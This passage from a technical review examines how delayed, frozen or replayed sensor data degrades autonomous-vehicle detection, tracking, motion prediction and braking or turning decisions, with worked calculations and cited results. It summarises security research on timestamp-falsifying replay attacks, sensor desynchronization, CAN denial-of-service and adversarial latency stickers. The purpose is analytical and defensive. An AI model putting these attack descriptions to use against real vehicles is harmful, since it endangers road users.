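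If all the samples are equally old, that period shrinks to a single moment, and a program passes both the strong and weak tests however late the data is. Only the first definition reflects the delay. In *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026) let the designer specify whether samples must match fixed times or only each other. When they shifted all the samples by 100 milliseconds, the misalignment was 100 milliseconds under the first kind of specification and zero under the second. A vehicle deciding whether to brake needs the first kind, because the decision depends on where things are now.

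### Displaced boxes or missing objects

Detection scores count a predicted box as wrong if it is too far from the car's true position, even when the model has found the car. MVXNet's fall from 84.1 to 9.7 therefore doesn't mean that it stopped detecting nearly nine cars in ten. KITTI's standard test for cars requires an overlap of at least 0.7, calculated as the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total volume they cover together.

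For two identical boxes of length L, one shifted lengthwise by a distance d, the overlap is

(L − d) / (L + d).

For a car 4 metres long, the overlap (intersection over union) between the detected and true boxes drops below 0.7 when the detected box is shifted lengthwise by 0.71 metres, and below 0.5 at 1.33 metres. A vehicle driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.39 metres between two KITTI frames. If its LiDAR is one frame late, a parked car that the model detects perfectly in the old point cloud has an overlap of 0.48, so it counts as both a missed car and a false detection.

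Displacement probably explains much of the drop, but not all of it. In an example from Shahriar and colleagues, with the LiDAR five frames late, most boxes shift towards the objects' earlier positions and some objects go undetected. The difference matters for safety because a box 1.4 metres out of place may use up part of a safety margin, while an undetected car gives the vehicle nothing to brake for.

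The time between frames also differs across the datasets. Researchers usually evaluate nuScenes on labelled frames half a second apart. If the BEVFusion tests did the same, their one-frame delay was five times as long as MVXNet's, so the two models' scores don't show which is more sensitive to a given delay in seconds.

Part of the displacement is also easy to correct. A vehicle measures how far it has moved and turned since the LiDAR captured a frame, so it can shift the old points to where they would appear from its current position. Engineers call this ego-motion compensation. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on nuScenes with another camera–LiDAR detector, CMT. The table gives mAP across all object types, and objects count as moving if they travel faster than 0.2 metres a second.

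| Objects | No delay | LiDAR 0.5 seconds late | Same delay, with ego-motion compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.3 | 24.8 | 54.1 |
| Static | 61.0 | 22.8 | 58.6 |
| Moving | 36.8 | 9.0 | 11.9 |

The correction recovered about 64% of the overall loss, and nearly all of the loss for static objects. For moving objects it recovered only about a tenth, because it accounts for the vehicle's own motion but not theirs. A second detector, UniBEV, showed the same pattern. Training a model on delayed data can recover more. Wang and colleagues propose this, as do Fan, Zuo and colleagues in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025).

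Shahriar and colleagues don't mention ego-motion compensation, so their detection scores probably exaggerate how much an ordinary delay affects a vehicle that uses it. But compensation depends on correct timestamps. If an old frame carries a current timestamp, the software calculates that the vehicle has hardly moved since the capture and leaves the points where they are. The scores therefore represent attacks that falsify timestamps better than they represent a stream that is simply late.

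### How the design of the fusion program changes the result

Kuhse and colleagues had found in *Sync or Sink?* that camera–LiDAR detection was moderately robust to misaligned images but especially sensitive to misaligned LiDAR. Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* to four detectors that combine the sensors at different stages. They selected four short drives from KITTI and delayed one sensor at a time by 200 to 1,600 milliseconds. They measured recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, and counted an object as found only if the detection overlapped it by more than 0.5.

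In one drive, the test vehicle made a long left turn past parked cars at about 30 kilometres an hour. The table gives the recall for that drive.

| Detector | When it combines the sensors | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | LiDAR 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | Early, from raw data | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| EPNet | After extracting features from each sensor | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| CLOCs | Late, after each sensor has proposed objects | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
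| Frustum ConvNet | In stages, with one sensor filtering the other's data | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

No other vehicle was moving during this drive, so the losses came entirely from the test vehicle's own motion. At 30 kilometres an hour, it travels 1.67 metres in 200 milliseconds, enough to reduce the overlap of a parked car's box below the required level even without the turn. Ego-motion compensation largely removes this kind of error.

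The camera results have a different cause. CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet lost almost every car when only the image was late, even though the point cloud still showed the correct positions. Frustum ConvNet uses the image to choose which part of the point cloud to search, so an old image makes it search the wrong place. CLOCs combines objects proposed separately from each sensor, and when the image is old, the two sets of proposals no longer match.

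The fusion software in Autoware has a similar weakness. In their 2026 paper, Kuhse and colleagues tested a version that combines two camera images with each LiDAR scan and keeps a LiDAR box only if it matches an object in the images. They used the F1 score to compare its output for misaligned frames with its output for aligned ones. The score is 1 when the same objects appear in both outputs, and it falls when objects are missing or extra ones appear.

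With each sample up to 100 milliseconds from the reference moment, the average position error was 0.27 metres and the F1 score was 0.83. At up to 600 milliseconds, the position error rose only to 0.40 metres, but the F1 score dropped to 0.65. The position error covers only objects that the program still detects, so the average can stay small while the program misses more objects. The largest position errors were 3.5 metres for the smaller misalignment and 5.6 metres for the larger, far above the averages.

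Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that combining raw data early makes a detector more robust, because the model can use whatever good information remains in either sensor. Their early-fusion detector, VirConv-L, still had a recall of 0.85 in the left turn when the LiDAR was 1.6 seconds late. But MVXNet, which Shahriar and colleagues also classify as early fusion, lost 88.5% of its score after a single late LiDAR frame. Finkenzeller's team tested only one detector of each type, so other features of VirConv-L may account for its robustness.

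They also expected delays to do more harm in scenes with more movement, but found no clear pattern. This may be because they measured movement by how far objects shift in the camera image, which makes a straight highway with little traffic count as calm. But a vehicle at 100 kilometres an hour covers 5.6 metres in 200 milliseconds, more than the length of most cars, so an old box may not overlap the true one at all. On the highway drive, recall for CLOCs fell from 0.87 to zero when either sensor was 200 milliseconds late.

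A longer delay sometimes gave a better score than a shorter one. Finkenzeller and colleagues traced this to different cars passing through the same place at different times. An old frame of one car can match a current frame of another, and the detection still counts as correct because the scoring doesn't distinguish between cars.

### What happened in a complete driving system

Detection scores can't show whether a vehicle would crash, so Shahriar and colleagues also ran Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo. They used the replay attack described earlier, in which old LiDAR frames with current timestamps arrived among the genuine ones and repeatedly displaced new data.

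In one run, the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck at an intersection and hit it head-on, although nearby objects were within range of its sensors. In another, it braked hard for a car that had already passed, which could cause a rear-end collision. Using an old scan as if it were current can cause both errors, because the scan may have been taken before the truck arrived or while the car was still there.

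When old and new frames were mixed, the tracker could also treat the old and current images of one vehicle as two vehicles. The old scans disturbed the automated vehicle's estimate of its own position, and in one case the automated vehicle drifted into a kerb. A frozen stream would not necessarily cause the same errors, because it contains no new frames to conflict with the old ones.

The simulation also tested something different from the dataset experiments, because Autoware detected other vehicles mainly from LiDAR data. The simulated vehicle had three LiDARs, and its only camera was for traffic lights. The crashes therefore show that old LiDAR data is dangerous in a complete driving system, but they don't show what a mismatch between camera and LiDAR would do there. They are also individual demonstrations, so they don't indicate how often such an attack would cause a crash.

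Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested the attack on a real vehicle, where sensor noise and delays in the brakes and steering could change the outcome. An attacker would need access to the in-vehicle network and detailed knowledge of its sensors and structure, and might reveal the intrusion while gathering that knowledge. Natural variation in network delay, which the evaluation left out, could make the timing harder to control. The recorded datasets also have lower frame rates than most real-time systems. At a higher rate, a one-frame delay would be shorter, so objects would move less during it.

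## How frozen measurements mislead motion prediction

The motion predictor receives a history of positions, speeds and headings for each road user that perception tracks, and combines it with a map of the lanes. A car at a junction might turn or go straight, so most predictors give several possible paths, each with a probability.

*Recover to Predict* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of 250,000 driving scenes from six cities. The predictor receives 5 seconds of history at 10 steps a second and forecasts the next 6 seconds.

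The newest position in a road user's history matters most, because the forecast starts from it. The predictor in *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) also expresses the rest of the history relative to the road user's latest position and heading. If that position is out of date, the whole forecast starts in the wrong place.

The prediction error depends on whether the timestamp is correct. If it is, the software can calculate the data's age and extrapolate to the present. If an old frame arrives with a new timestamp, a moving car appears to have stopped.

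### Old data with a correct timestamp

If the newest frame is one second old, a six-second forecast made from it covers only five seconds of the future, because its first second has already passed. The planner has to skip that second. If it treats the start of the forecast as the present, it places a car moving at 10 metres a second about 10 metres behind its true position.

Skipping the first second still leaves an error, because the car's current position is itself a forecast. The simplest method assumes that the car has kept a constant velocity. Let x₀ and v₀ be its position and speed when the sensor captured the frame, a its acceleration since then, and T the age of the data. If the acceleration is constant, then

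true position = x₀ + v₀T + ½aT²

forecast position = x₀ + v₀T

error = ½aT².

If a car starts braking at 4 metres per second squared just after the frame, the position error quadruples each time the age of the data doubles, from 0.5 metres after half a second to 2 metres after one second and 8 metres after two.

When the planner forecasts h seconds ahead, the error grows to ½a(T + h)². A two-second forecast for the braking car is wrong by 8 metres with fresh data and by 18 metres with data one second old. Only 2 of the extra 10 metres come from the error in the current position. The other 8 arise because the forecast uses the old speed, which is 4 metres a second too high, for two more seconds.

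The same formula applies to turning. A car taking a bend with a 25-metre radius at 10 metres per second accelerates sideways at 10²/25 = 4 metres per second squared. If the last frame shows it just before the bend, a constant-velocity forecast puts it about 2 metres too far to the outside after one second, more than half the width of a typical lane. *DATA* (2025), a study of vehicles that share their sensor data, found that turns were harder to correct for at delays of 300 and 500 milliseconds. In one of its intersection scenes, the delay displaced objects by up to a full vehicle length.

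A predictor with a map can do better than this formula on a bend because the map shows where the lane goes, but the predictor still can't detect that a driver braked after the last frame.

### An old frame that looks new

An alpha-beta filter, one of the simplest tracking methods, shows what happens when the same frame arrives repeatedly with new timestamps. The filter stores an estimated position x and speed v. At each step of length Δt, it predicts the next position, compares this with the measurement z, and uses the difference (the residual r) to correct both estimates:

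predicted position = x + vΔt

r = z − predicted position

new x = predicted position + αr

new v = v + (β/Δt)r.

The constants α and β set how strongly each measurement changes the estimated position and speed. For example, a filter with α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and a step of 0.1 seconds might be correctly tracking a car at 10 metres a second when the measured position freezes at zero. At the next step the filter predicts 1 metre, but the measurement is still zero, so the residual is −1 metre. The estimated position becomes 0.5 metres and the estimated speed drops to 9 metres a second.

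| Repeated frames | True position (m) | Estimated position (m) | Estimated speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

After half a second, the car has moved 5 metres, but the filter estimates that it has moved only 0.58 metres and is travelling at little more than a third of its true speed.

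Suppose an automated vehicle is waiting to pull out at a junction, and this car was 15 metres from the vehicle's intended path when the stream froze. After five repeated frames, the car appears to be 14.4 metres away and moving at 3.6 metres a second, so it should take about four seconds to arrive. It is really 10 metres away and will arrive in one second. Because its estimated speed has been falling, it also looks as if it is braking to give way. A predictor that extrapolated this slowdown would forecast a stop well short of the vehicle's path, and the vehicle might pull out in front of the car.

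A plausibility check might catch the apparent braking in this example, because it averages almost 13 metres per second squared, more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. But the filter's errors are proportional to the car's speed, so a car crossing at 5 metres per second would appear to brake at about 6.4 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible.

The effect changes if the automated vehicle is moving, because a LiDAR measures positions relative to itself. To place an object on the map, the software adds the measured position to the vehicle's position. If the LiDAR frame repeats while the vehicle's position stays up to date, everything in the frame appears to travel with the vehicle. A parked car 30 metres ahead then seems to be driving forward at the vehicle's speed.

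If the vehicle's estimate of its own position freezes instead and the LiDAR stays live, the parked car appears to drive towards the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues tested a milder error of this kind by shifting the vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre in nuScenes data. In their example, the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the automated one. This was a proof of concept, so it doesn't indicate how often such an error would occur.

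Some sensors, including radar, measure speed directly. A repeated radar frame contains the old speed as well as the old position, so it reports a moving object whose position has stopped changing. The estimated speed then depends on how much weight the filter gives to each measurement, and it may not fall as far as in the table.

### Why the filter does not become less certain

Many vehicles use a Kalman filter, which works like an alpha-beta filter but calculates its own correction strengths from the uncertainty of its estimates. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) gives the equations for a filter that tracks the car ahead. Each cycle has a prediction step, which increases the uncertainty, and a correction step, which uses a new measurement to reduce it.

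During an ordinary gap in the data, only the prediction step runs, so the uncertainty grows with every missed frame and a cautious planner can leave more room. When old frames arrive as if they were new, the correction step keeps running too. Ma and colleagues note that the uncertainty calculation depends on the sensor's expected noise, not on the measured values. The estimate from a frozen stream is therefore wrong, but its calculated uncertainty is as low as it would be with live data.

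Complete driving systems add their own rules on top of the filter. Zhang and colleagues report that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths an object's path before prediction and may not forecast its motion if it is moving too slowly. These steps protect against false motion caused by noise around a parked car. But if a repeated frame lowers a moving car's estimated speed far enough, Apollo could stop forecasting its motion. Apollo also relies mainly on lane information when the road has clear markings, and uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without them. The same frozen history could therefore lead to different forecasts depending on the road's markings.

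### Scoring forecasts against the present

Standard perception tests compare a program's output with the frame it was given, even if the scene has changed by the time the program finishes. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a test that compares the program's latest output with the current scene at every moment of a video. While the program is still processing a new frame, the test uses its previous output, which is last-value hold applied to perception.

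"Towards Streaming Perception" tested object detection on city driving videos recorded at 30 frames a second. The detection score was 38.0 out of 100 under the standard method, which ignores processing time. It fell to 6.2 when detections were compared with where objects were by the time processing finished. Tracking objects, forecasting their current positions and choosing more carefully which frames to process raised the score to 17.8. Simulating unlimited graphics processors raised it only to 20.3, so adding processors would not make up for the delay.

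If a program becomes free just before the next frame arrives, the newest frame available is almost a full interval old. Waiting a few milliseconds for the next frame can give a fresher result than processing the old one immediately.

These scores are six years old and measure boxes in a flat image, so they don't show how current systems perform. The method is still useful because a test that scores each frame separately can't detect late output. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applied the idea to three-dimensional detection, with delays sampled from a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles.

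Motion prediction research has been slower to adopt such tests. A 2025 review, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, found that researchers evaluate most methods by comparing forecasts with recorded paths, so the forecasts don't affect how any vehicle drives. It also warns that a model can score well while being too slow for real use.

### Losing the newest positions

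The closest measured case to a frozen stream is a car that is temporarily hidden, for example behind a truck. *Streaming Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Pang, Ramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses Argoverse tracking data to build a test in which predictors must make a new forecast for every vehicle in every frame, including vehicles that are out of sight. A predictor needs a vehicle's current position to start from, so the positions of hidden vehicles have to be filled in.

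The table gives results for VectorNet, a predictor that made six forecasts for each vehicle. Each figure is the distance in metres from the endpoint of the best forecast to the vehicle's true position.

| How the missing positions were filled in | Hidden moving vehicles | Visible moving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 4.05 | 1.70 |
| VectorNet's own most likely earlier forecast | 3.22 | 1.70 |
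| The same, with successive forecasts combined | 3.03 | 1.67 |

When a Kalman filter filled the gaps, VectorNet's error was more than twice as large for hidden vehicles as for visible ones (9.39 versus 4.63 metres when it could make only one forecast). VectorNet's own earlier forecasts filled the gaps better because they took account of the map and the surrounding traffic, which the Kalman filter ignored.

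A frozen LiDAR stream could be worse than a truck blocking the view, because it affects every object the sensor detects, while the truck hides only a few vehicles and the rest of the scene stays up to date. The software in Pang and colleagues' test also knew which vehicles were hidden, but software that receives a repeated frame gets no sign that anything is missing. However, some of the hidden vehicles may have been harder to forecast for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so the missing positions may not explain the whole difference.

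### Losing the oldest positions

Most recent studies of incomplete data remove the start of the history and keep the newest positions. The table shows how predictors performed on Argoverse 2 when they received only the last second of history instead of all five. The figures are again the endpoint error, in metres, of the best of six forecasts, six seconds ahead.

| Predictor | Tested by | Five seconds of history | One second of history |
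|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | Zhou and colleagues | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| DeMo | Zhou and colleagues | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| DeMo with added training for short histories | Zhou and colleagues | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| DeMo, carrying information between forecasts | Prutsch and colleagues | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| SHARP | Prutsch and colleagues | 1.20 | 1.48 |

Losing four-fifths of the history raised QCNet's error by only 0.27 metres, and suitable training almost eliminated DeMo's loss of accuracy. But all the predictors still received the current position, so these results don't show that they can cope with a frozen stream.

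These results apply more to the period after a freeze ends. If the tracker has lost a car and must start again, the predictor receives a short but current history, which is the situation these studies test. At first, the predictor may produce no forecast. In another of Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations, a nearby car was repeatedly misidentified as a motorcycle until the tracker discarded its history, and the predictor produced no forecast because the new track was less than half a second long. For such failures, *HiMAP* (2026) proposes a fallback that reconstructs each object's recent movement from stored detections, without the tracker.

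Predictors that reuse information from earlier forecasts might keep making errors after a freeze ends. Prutsch and colleagues tested part of this by adding random errors of up to 5 metres to the endpoints of SHARP's previous forecasts. The error of its new forecasts rose only from 1.19 to 1.23 metres, but the new position measurements were correct throughout. Pang and colleagues tested an LSTM, a neural network with a running memory. It reduced the error for hidden vehicles only to 3.74 metres, compared with 3.03 for their own method, because poor data from the hidden period corrupted its memory and affected later frames.

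### How a learned predictor might respond to repeated frames

A learned predictor relies on patterns in its training data, which rarely include faulty histories. *RMP-YOLO* (2024) found that every road user selected for scoring in both Argoverse datasets had a complete history, and that in Waymo's dataset, such road users were visible for an average of 97% of their history. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that researchers train models on correct past paths, while the paths available while driving are often noisy or incomplete. By contrast, 85.4% of the histories in a pedestrian benchmark used by *ObsBridge* (2026) were incomplete.

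Five repeated frames would give a predictor 4.5 seconds of steady driving followed by half a second in which the car doesn't move. Real cars don't stop that abruptly, so the predictor's training data would contain few similar examples. It might forecast that the car will stay stopped, or it might give more weight to the earlier motion and forecast that the car will drive on from the frozen position. If the tracker has smoothed the positions first, the history looks more like ordinary braking, which makes a forecast of a stop more likely.

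Methods that repair incomplete histories may not help against frozen measurements. Zhou and colleagues train their model to reconstruct missing early positions from later ones, and *TaPD* (2026) also fills in missing parts of the history. But when a frame is repeated, the history has no missing positions to fill in, and its latest positions are wrong.

Very few studies have tested how a motion predictor responds to a deliberate freeze, and the available results concern other kinds of late or missing data. *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a predictor on nuScenes with one frame, two frames and 60% of the data missing, and the predictor's accuracy fell as more data was removed. The same paper reports that research on missing data has focused on pedestrians and largely neglected automated vehicles. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language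 Models* (2025) tested delays of one and two seconds, but it delayed a language model's description of the scene, not the positions of other road users.

### Attacks that create a false path

Security research on motion prediction has concentrated on attackers who choose what the vehicle sees. Ma and colleagues simulated an attacker who changed a camera's distance and speed measurements to produce false collision warnings or suppress real ones. The attacker had to know the filter's settings and calculate a new change at every step. The attack succeeded with 25 steps (1.25 seconds) of preparation but failed without any.

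*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that makes a stationary object appear to move without altering the data stream. A specially designed pattern on the object makes its detected position shift as the vehicle approaches and sees it from new angles. In one test, the false movement affected prediction and planning, and the vehicle braked unnecessarily.

Attacks that mislead prediction with a designed path have to produce a convincing error over many frames. Zhang and colleagues note that keeping a prediction wrong for six frames is much harder than doing so for one. Freezing the stream avoids this difficulty, because every repeated frame shows the object in the same false position and the attacker doesn't have to design a path.

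However, the attacker has far less control over the result. If the automated vehicle is standing still, a freeze can make a moving car appear to stop, but it can't make a parked car appear to pull out. Freezing the stream while the road is empty would hide a car that arrives later, but the attacker can make a car seem to give way only if it is already approaching when the freeze begins.

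## How old data changes braking, following and turning decisions

After the software forecasts the surrounding traffic, the planner decides whether to brake, keep following or turn. Old data does harm at this stage if the planner would have decided differently with current data. The effect is easiest to calculate for one car following another.

### A frozen gap while the car ahead brakes

Suppose two cars are driving 45 metres apart at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), and both can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The follower's measurement of the gap freezes when the leader starts to brake. The follower's software still reads a steady 45 metres, so the car holds its speed.

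From 30 metres a second, each car needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. The leader therefore stops 45 + 75 = 120 metres ahead of where the follower was when the freeze began. If the freeze lasts T seconds, the follower drives 30T metres before it brakes, and then another 75. The gap left at the end is

120 − (30T + 75) = 45 − 30T.

Every second of freeze costs 30 metres, so a freeze of more than 1.5 seconds ends in a collision.

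| Length of freeze (s) | Error in the gap reading when the freeze ends (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Follower stops 30 m behind the leader |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | Follower stops 15 m behind the leader |
| 1.5 | 6.75 | Follower stops just as it reaches the leader |
| 1.6 | 7.7 | Collision at 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 2.0 | 12.0 | Collision at 12 m/s (43 km/h) |

The error in the reading is a poor measure of the danger. After 1.5 seconds the true gap is still 38 metres, but the leader has slowed by 9 metres a second and the follower hasn't slowed at all. Even when the follower brakes, it keeps closing at 9 metres a second until the leader stops, because their brakes are equally strong.

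The follower has other delays too. If processing the data and applying the brakes take half a second, about as long as He and Shi measured from perception to decision alone, the longest safe freeze drops to 1.0 seconds. More generally, for two cars at the same speed v, it is

T = g/v + (v/2)(1/a_L − 1/a_F) − d,

where g is the gap, a_L and a_F are the braking rates of the leader and follower, and d is the sum of the other delays. The formula applies when the leader can brake at least as hard as the follower. With equal brakes the middle term disappears, and the safe freeze is simply the time gap between the cars minus the other delays. If the leader can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower only at 6, the limit drops to 0.375 seconds, less than four frames from a LiDAR running at 10 frames a second.

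Constant-speed extrapolation wouldn't help in this example, because the last measurement showed both cars at the same speed, so the extrapolated gap would also be 45 metres. A second sensor might help, since a working camera could show the leader's brake lights.

### Acting late and acting on a hazard that has gone

Old data can make a vehicle react too late to a real hazard, as in the braking example, or react to a hazard that no longer exists. If the stream freezes while the car ahead is braking, and that car then speeds up or leaves the lane, the automated vehicle may keep braking for it.

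Unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. With the automated vehicle as the leader in the same calculation, a driver 45 metres behind it with equally good brakes has 1.5 seconds to react. Shahriar and colleagues' simulated vehicle, described earlier, made both errors.

*Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pair of errors at traffic lights. A vehicle still using an old image of a green light may run a red one, while a vehicle using an old image of a red light waits after the light has turned green. The delay has no effect if the light hasn't changed since the image was taken.

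The attack left the camera working but slowed Pix2Seq, the program that finds objects in its images. Pix2Seq lists objects one at a time until it produces an end marker. A specially designed pattern, such as a sticker, made the program less likely to produce this marker, so it kept running. The time to process an image rose from about 0.1 seconds to about 3.2. In a 40-second run, this reduced the number of images the program could process from some 400 to about 12.

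The results were therefore 3.2 seconds old when they came out. If the vehicle kept using each result until the next one was ready, its data would be up to 6.4 seconds old, and 4.8 seconds on average.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect in the CARLA simulator. All 40 runs in which the attacked vehicle followed another car ended in a collision. There were no collisions without the attack. In one example, the program's output still showed the other car far ahead after the vehicles had collided. The attacked vehicle also ran a red light.

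The controller tried to correct for delay. When the timestamps showed that a detection was late, it estimated the other car's current position by assuming a constant speed. But controllers of this kind usually predict only about 2 seconds ahead, and the delay was longer.

The collisions can't be attributed to delay alone, because the attack also caused false detections. Chen and colleagues didn't separate the two effects by testing the same delay with correct detections. The braking calculation suggests that a 3.2-second delay would be enough to cause a collision at an ordinary following distance if the car ahead braked hard. They tested only one detector, and the attacker had full knowledge of how it worked.

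The simulated traffic light was green for 20 seconds and red for 15. With data 4.8 seconds old on average, the vehicle would have the wrong colour for about 4.8 seconds after each change. It would treat a red light as green for about 14% of the cycle. The old colour would still be correct for nearly three-quarters of the cycle, so a few runs past a traffic light could easily fail to reveal the problem.

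### Following in steady and changing traffic

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Safety of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems under CAN Denial-of-Service Attacks*, tested it under a denial-of-service attack on the in-vehicle network. They connected openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to the CARLA driving simulator through a simulated CAN bus. The following car's response stayed within bounds when the lead car kept a nearly steady speed, but safety deteriorated temporarily when the lead car's speed varied.

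The researchers also derived a limit on the sensing delay. If the delay stays below this limit, the car returns to its normal following distance after a small disturbance during steady driving. A system could meet the limit and still fail to stop in time when the car ahead brakes hard.

A constant delay can cause trouble even when nobody brakes hard. Li, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, represent denial of service as a delay ω in two of the controller's inputs:

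a(t) = f(s(t − ω), v(t), Δv(t − ω)).

Here a is the car's acceleration, s is the gap to the car ahead, Δv is the difference in speed between the two cars, and v is the car's own speed, which remains up to date. The function f is a standard model of how drivers and cruise controls follow other cars.

In one simulation, 20 cars drove on a circular road 200 metres long. Ten had adaptive cruise control, and an attack delayed the measurements of five of those by one second. Speeds stayed close to normal, but more stop-and-go waves formed and some gaps became very small. Delayed feedback can cause such waves because a car starts braking after the gap has shrunk and keeps braking after the gap has begun to widen again. The car behind then has to respond to both errors.

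The result is probably mild largely because the traffic is slow. With 10 metres of road for each car, the model's settings imply an average speed of about 3 metres a second. At that speed, a car with cruise control would leave a gap of about 13 metres, or more than four seconds, so a one-second delay would use up less than a quarter of it. The result is weak evidence of how the same delay would affect driving on a motorway, where the time gap may be 1.5 seconds.

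A later model of attacks on cruise control shows that their effects depend heavily on the surrounding traffic. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (Li, Liu and Yang, 2025) simulates ten cars on a 300-metre circular road. In one attack, dropped messages left the attacked cars with measurements of the gap and speed difference that were at least six seconds old and changed only once a second.

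Even with data that old, cars collided only when the attack hit two cars in a row. The collisions came about 20 seconds into the attack with settings for petrol or diesel cars, and about 26 seconds with settings for electric ones. They came sooner with delays of eight and nine seconds. When the attacked cars were not adjacent, the unaffected cars between them probably smoothed out the disturbance. No car in the simulation had to brake suddenly, which is what makes a delay of more than 1.5 seconds dangerous in the worked example.

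The same study includes a "freezing attack", called a Fixed-Speed Attack, that differs from a frozen sensor stream. It holds the car at the speed it had when the attack began, while the car's measurements of the gap and speed difference keep updating. In the equation, the attack fixes the value that the cruise controller uses for the car's own speed. This attack also caused collisions only when it hit two neighbouring cars, after about 16 seconds for petrol or diesel cars and 20 seconds for electric ones.

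A car under the Fixed-Speed Attack has current information about the gap but can't adjust its speed properly. These results therefore don't show what happens when the measurement of the car ahead freezes, because the car can then still change its speed but has no current information about the gap to base the change on.

### Turning across traffic

A vehicle turning across oncoming traffic must judge whether it can clear the other lane before the next car arrives. Suppose the turn takes 4 seconds, and the last measurement shows an oncoming car 75 metres away, travelling at 15 metres a second. The car should arrive in 5 seconds, leaving a margin of 1 second.

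If the software treats that measurement as current, each second of its age removes a second of margin, whatever the oncoming car's speed. When the measurement is 1 second old, no margin is left. When it is 1.5 seconds old, the oncoming car arrives half a second before the turning vehicle is clear.

A correct timestamp lets the software recover most of the margin, but it doesn't reveal a car that came into view after the freeze. If the old data instead shows a car that has already passed, the error is usually less serious, because the vehicle waits longer than it needs to.

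A turn is also harder to correct than a decision to keep following. When fresh data arrives, a following car can brake harder, but a turning car may already be in the oncoming lane, where stopping would leave it in the path of an approaching car.

*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how delay affects such decisions when an automated vehicle is uncertain and asks a remote human operator for help. For example, the vehicle might ask whether a gap is large enough for a left turn. The right answer may be "Go" when the operator sees the scene but "Wait" by the time the vehicle carries out the instruction.

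The study used CARLA to simulate three manoeuvres with another vehicle approaching, with 100 trials for each setting. A simulated operator told the vehicle to hold back if the estimated probability of a collision exceeded 0.3. One version of the operator assumed the vehicle would act immediately, while the other estimated the risk at the time the instruction would take effect. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision.

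| Manoeuvre | Delay (ms) | Delay ignored | Delay taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 200 | 46.0 | 12.0 |
| Left turn | 300 | 49.0 | 16.3 |
| Left turn | 400 | 53.8 | 37.1 |
| Right turn | 200 | 80.8 | 9.0 |
| Right turn | 300 | 82.8 | 34.0 |
| Right turn | 400 | 97.3 | 72.8 |
| Merge | 200 | 100 | 16.0 |
| Merge | 300 | 100 | 37.0 |
| Merge | 400 | 100 | 66.0 |

Accounting for the delay prevented many collisions at 200 milliseconds but far fewer at 400. The planner looked only 400 milliseconds ahead, which may explain why the correction helped less at the longer delay.

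Delayed data could also postpone the warning by much longer than the data delay itself. In the left turn, a 100-millisecond delay postponed the recognition of high risk by 0.71 seconds, and a 150-millisecond delay postponed it by 1.58 seconds. With delays above 200 milliseconds, the estimated risk did not cross the threshold before the collision. Xie and colleagues note that the turn was abrupt and that their motion predictor, a type of Kalman filter, may not have forecast it reliably.

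These tests delayed the operator's decision rather than sensor data, though in both cases the vehicle acts on an outdated view of the road. The collision rates also lack a no-delay baseline. The 100% collision rate for merging suggests that the scenario was set up to produce a conflict, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two methods than for estimating the risk on a real road.

### Steering from an old position

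Steering depends on the vehicle's position in its lane, which can also become outdated. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is driving at 30 metres a second in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side. Its lane measurement freezes on a straight section just before a bend with a radius of 500 metres. If it continues straight on, its sideways error after T seconds is approximately

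v²T²/(2R) = 0.9T² metres,

where R is the radius of the bend. The car starts to leave its lane after a little less than one second.

Steering can also go wrong on a straight road, because the controller keeps correcting an error it has already fixed. Suppose the frozen measurement shows the car 0.3 metres left of centre, and the controller steers right, accelerating the car sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared. After two seconds, the car has moved 1 metre and is 0.7 metres right of centre. The measurement still shows it to the left, so the controller keeps steering right and the car soon crosses the lane marking.

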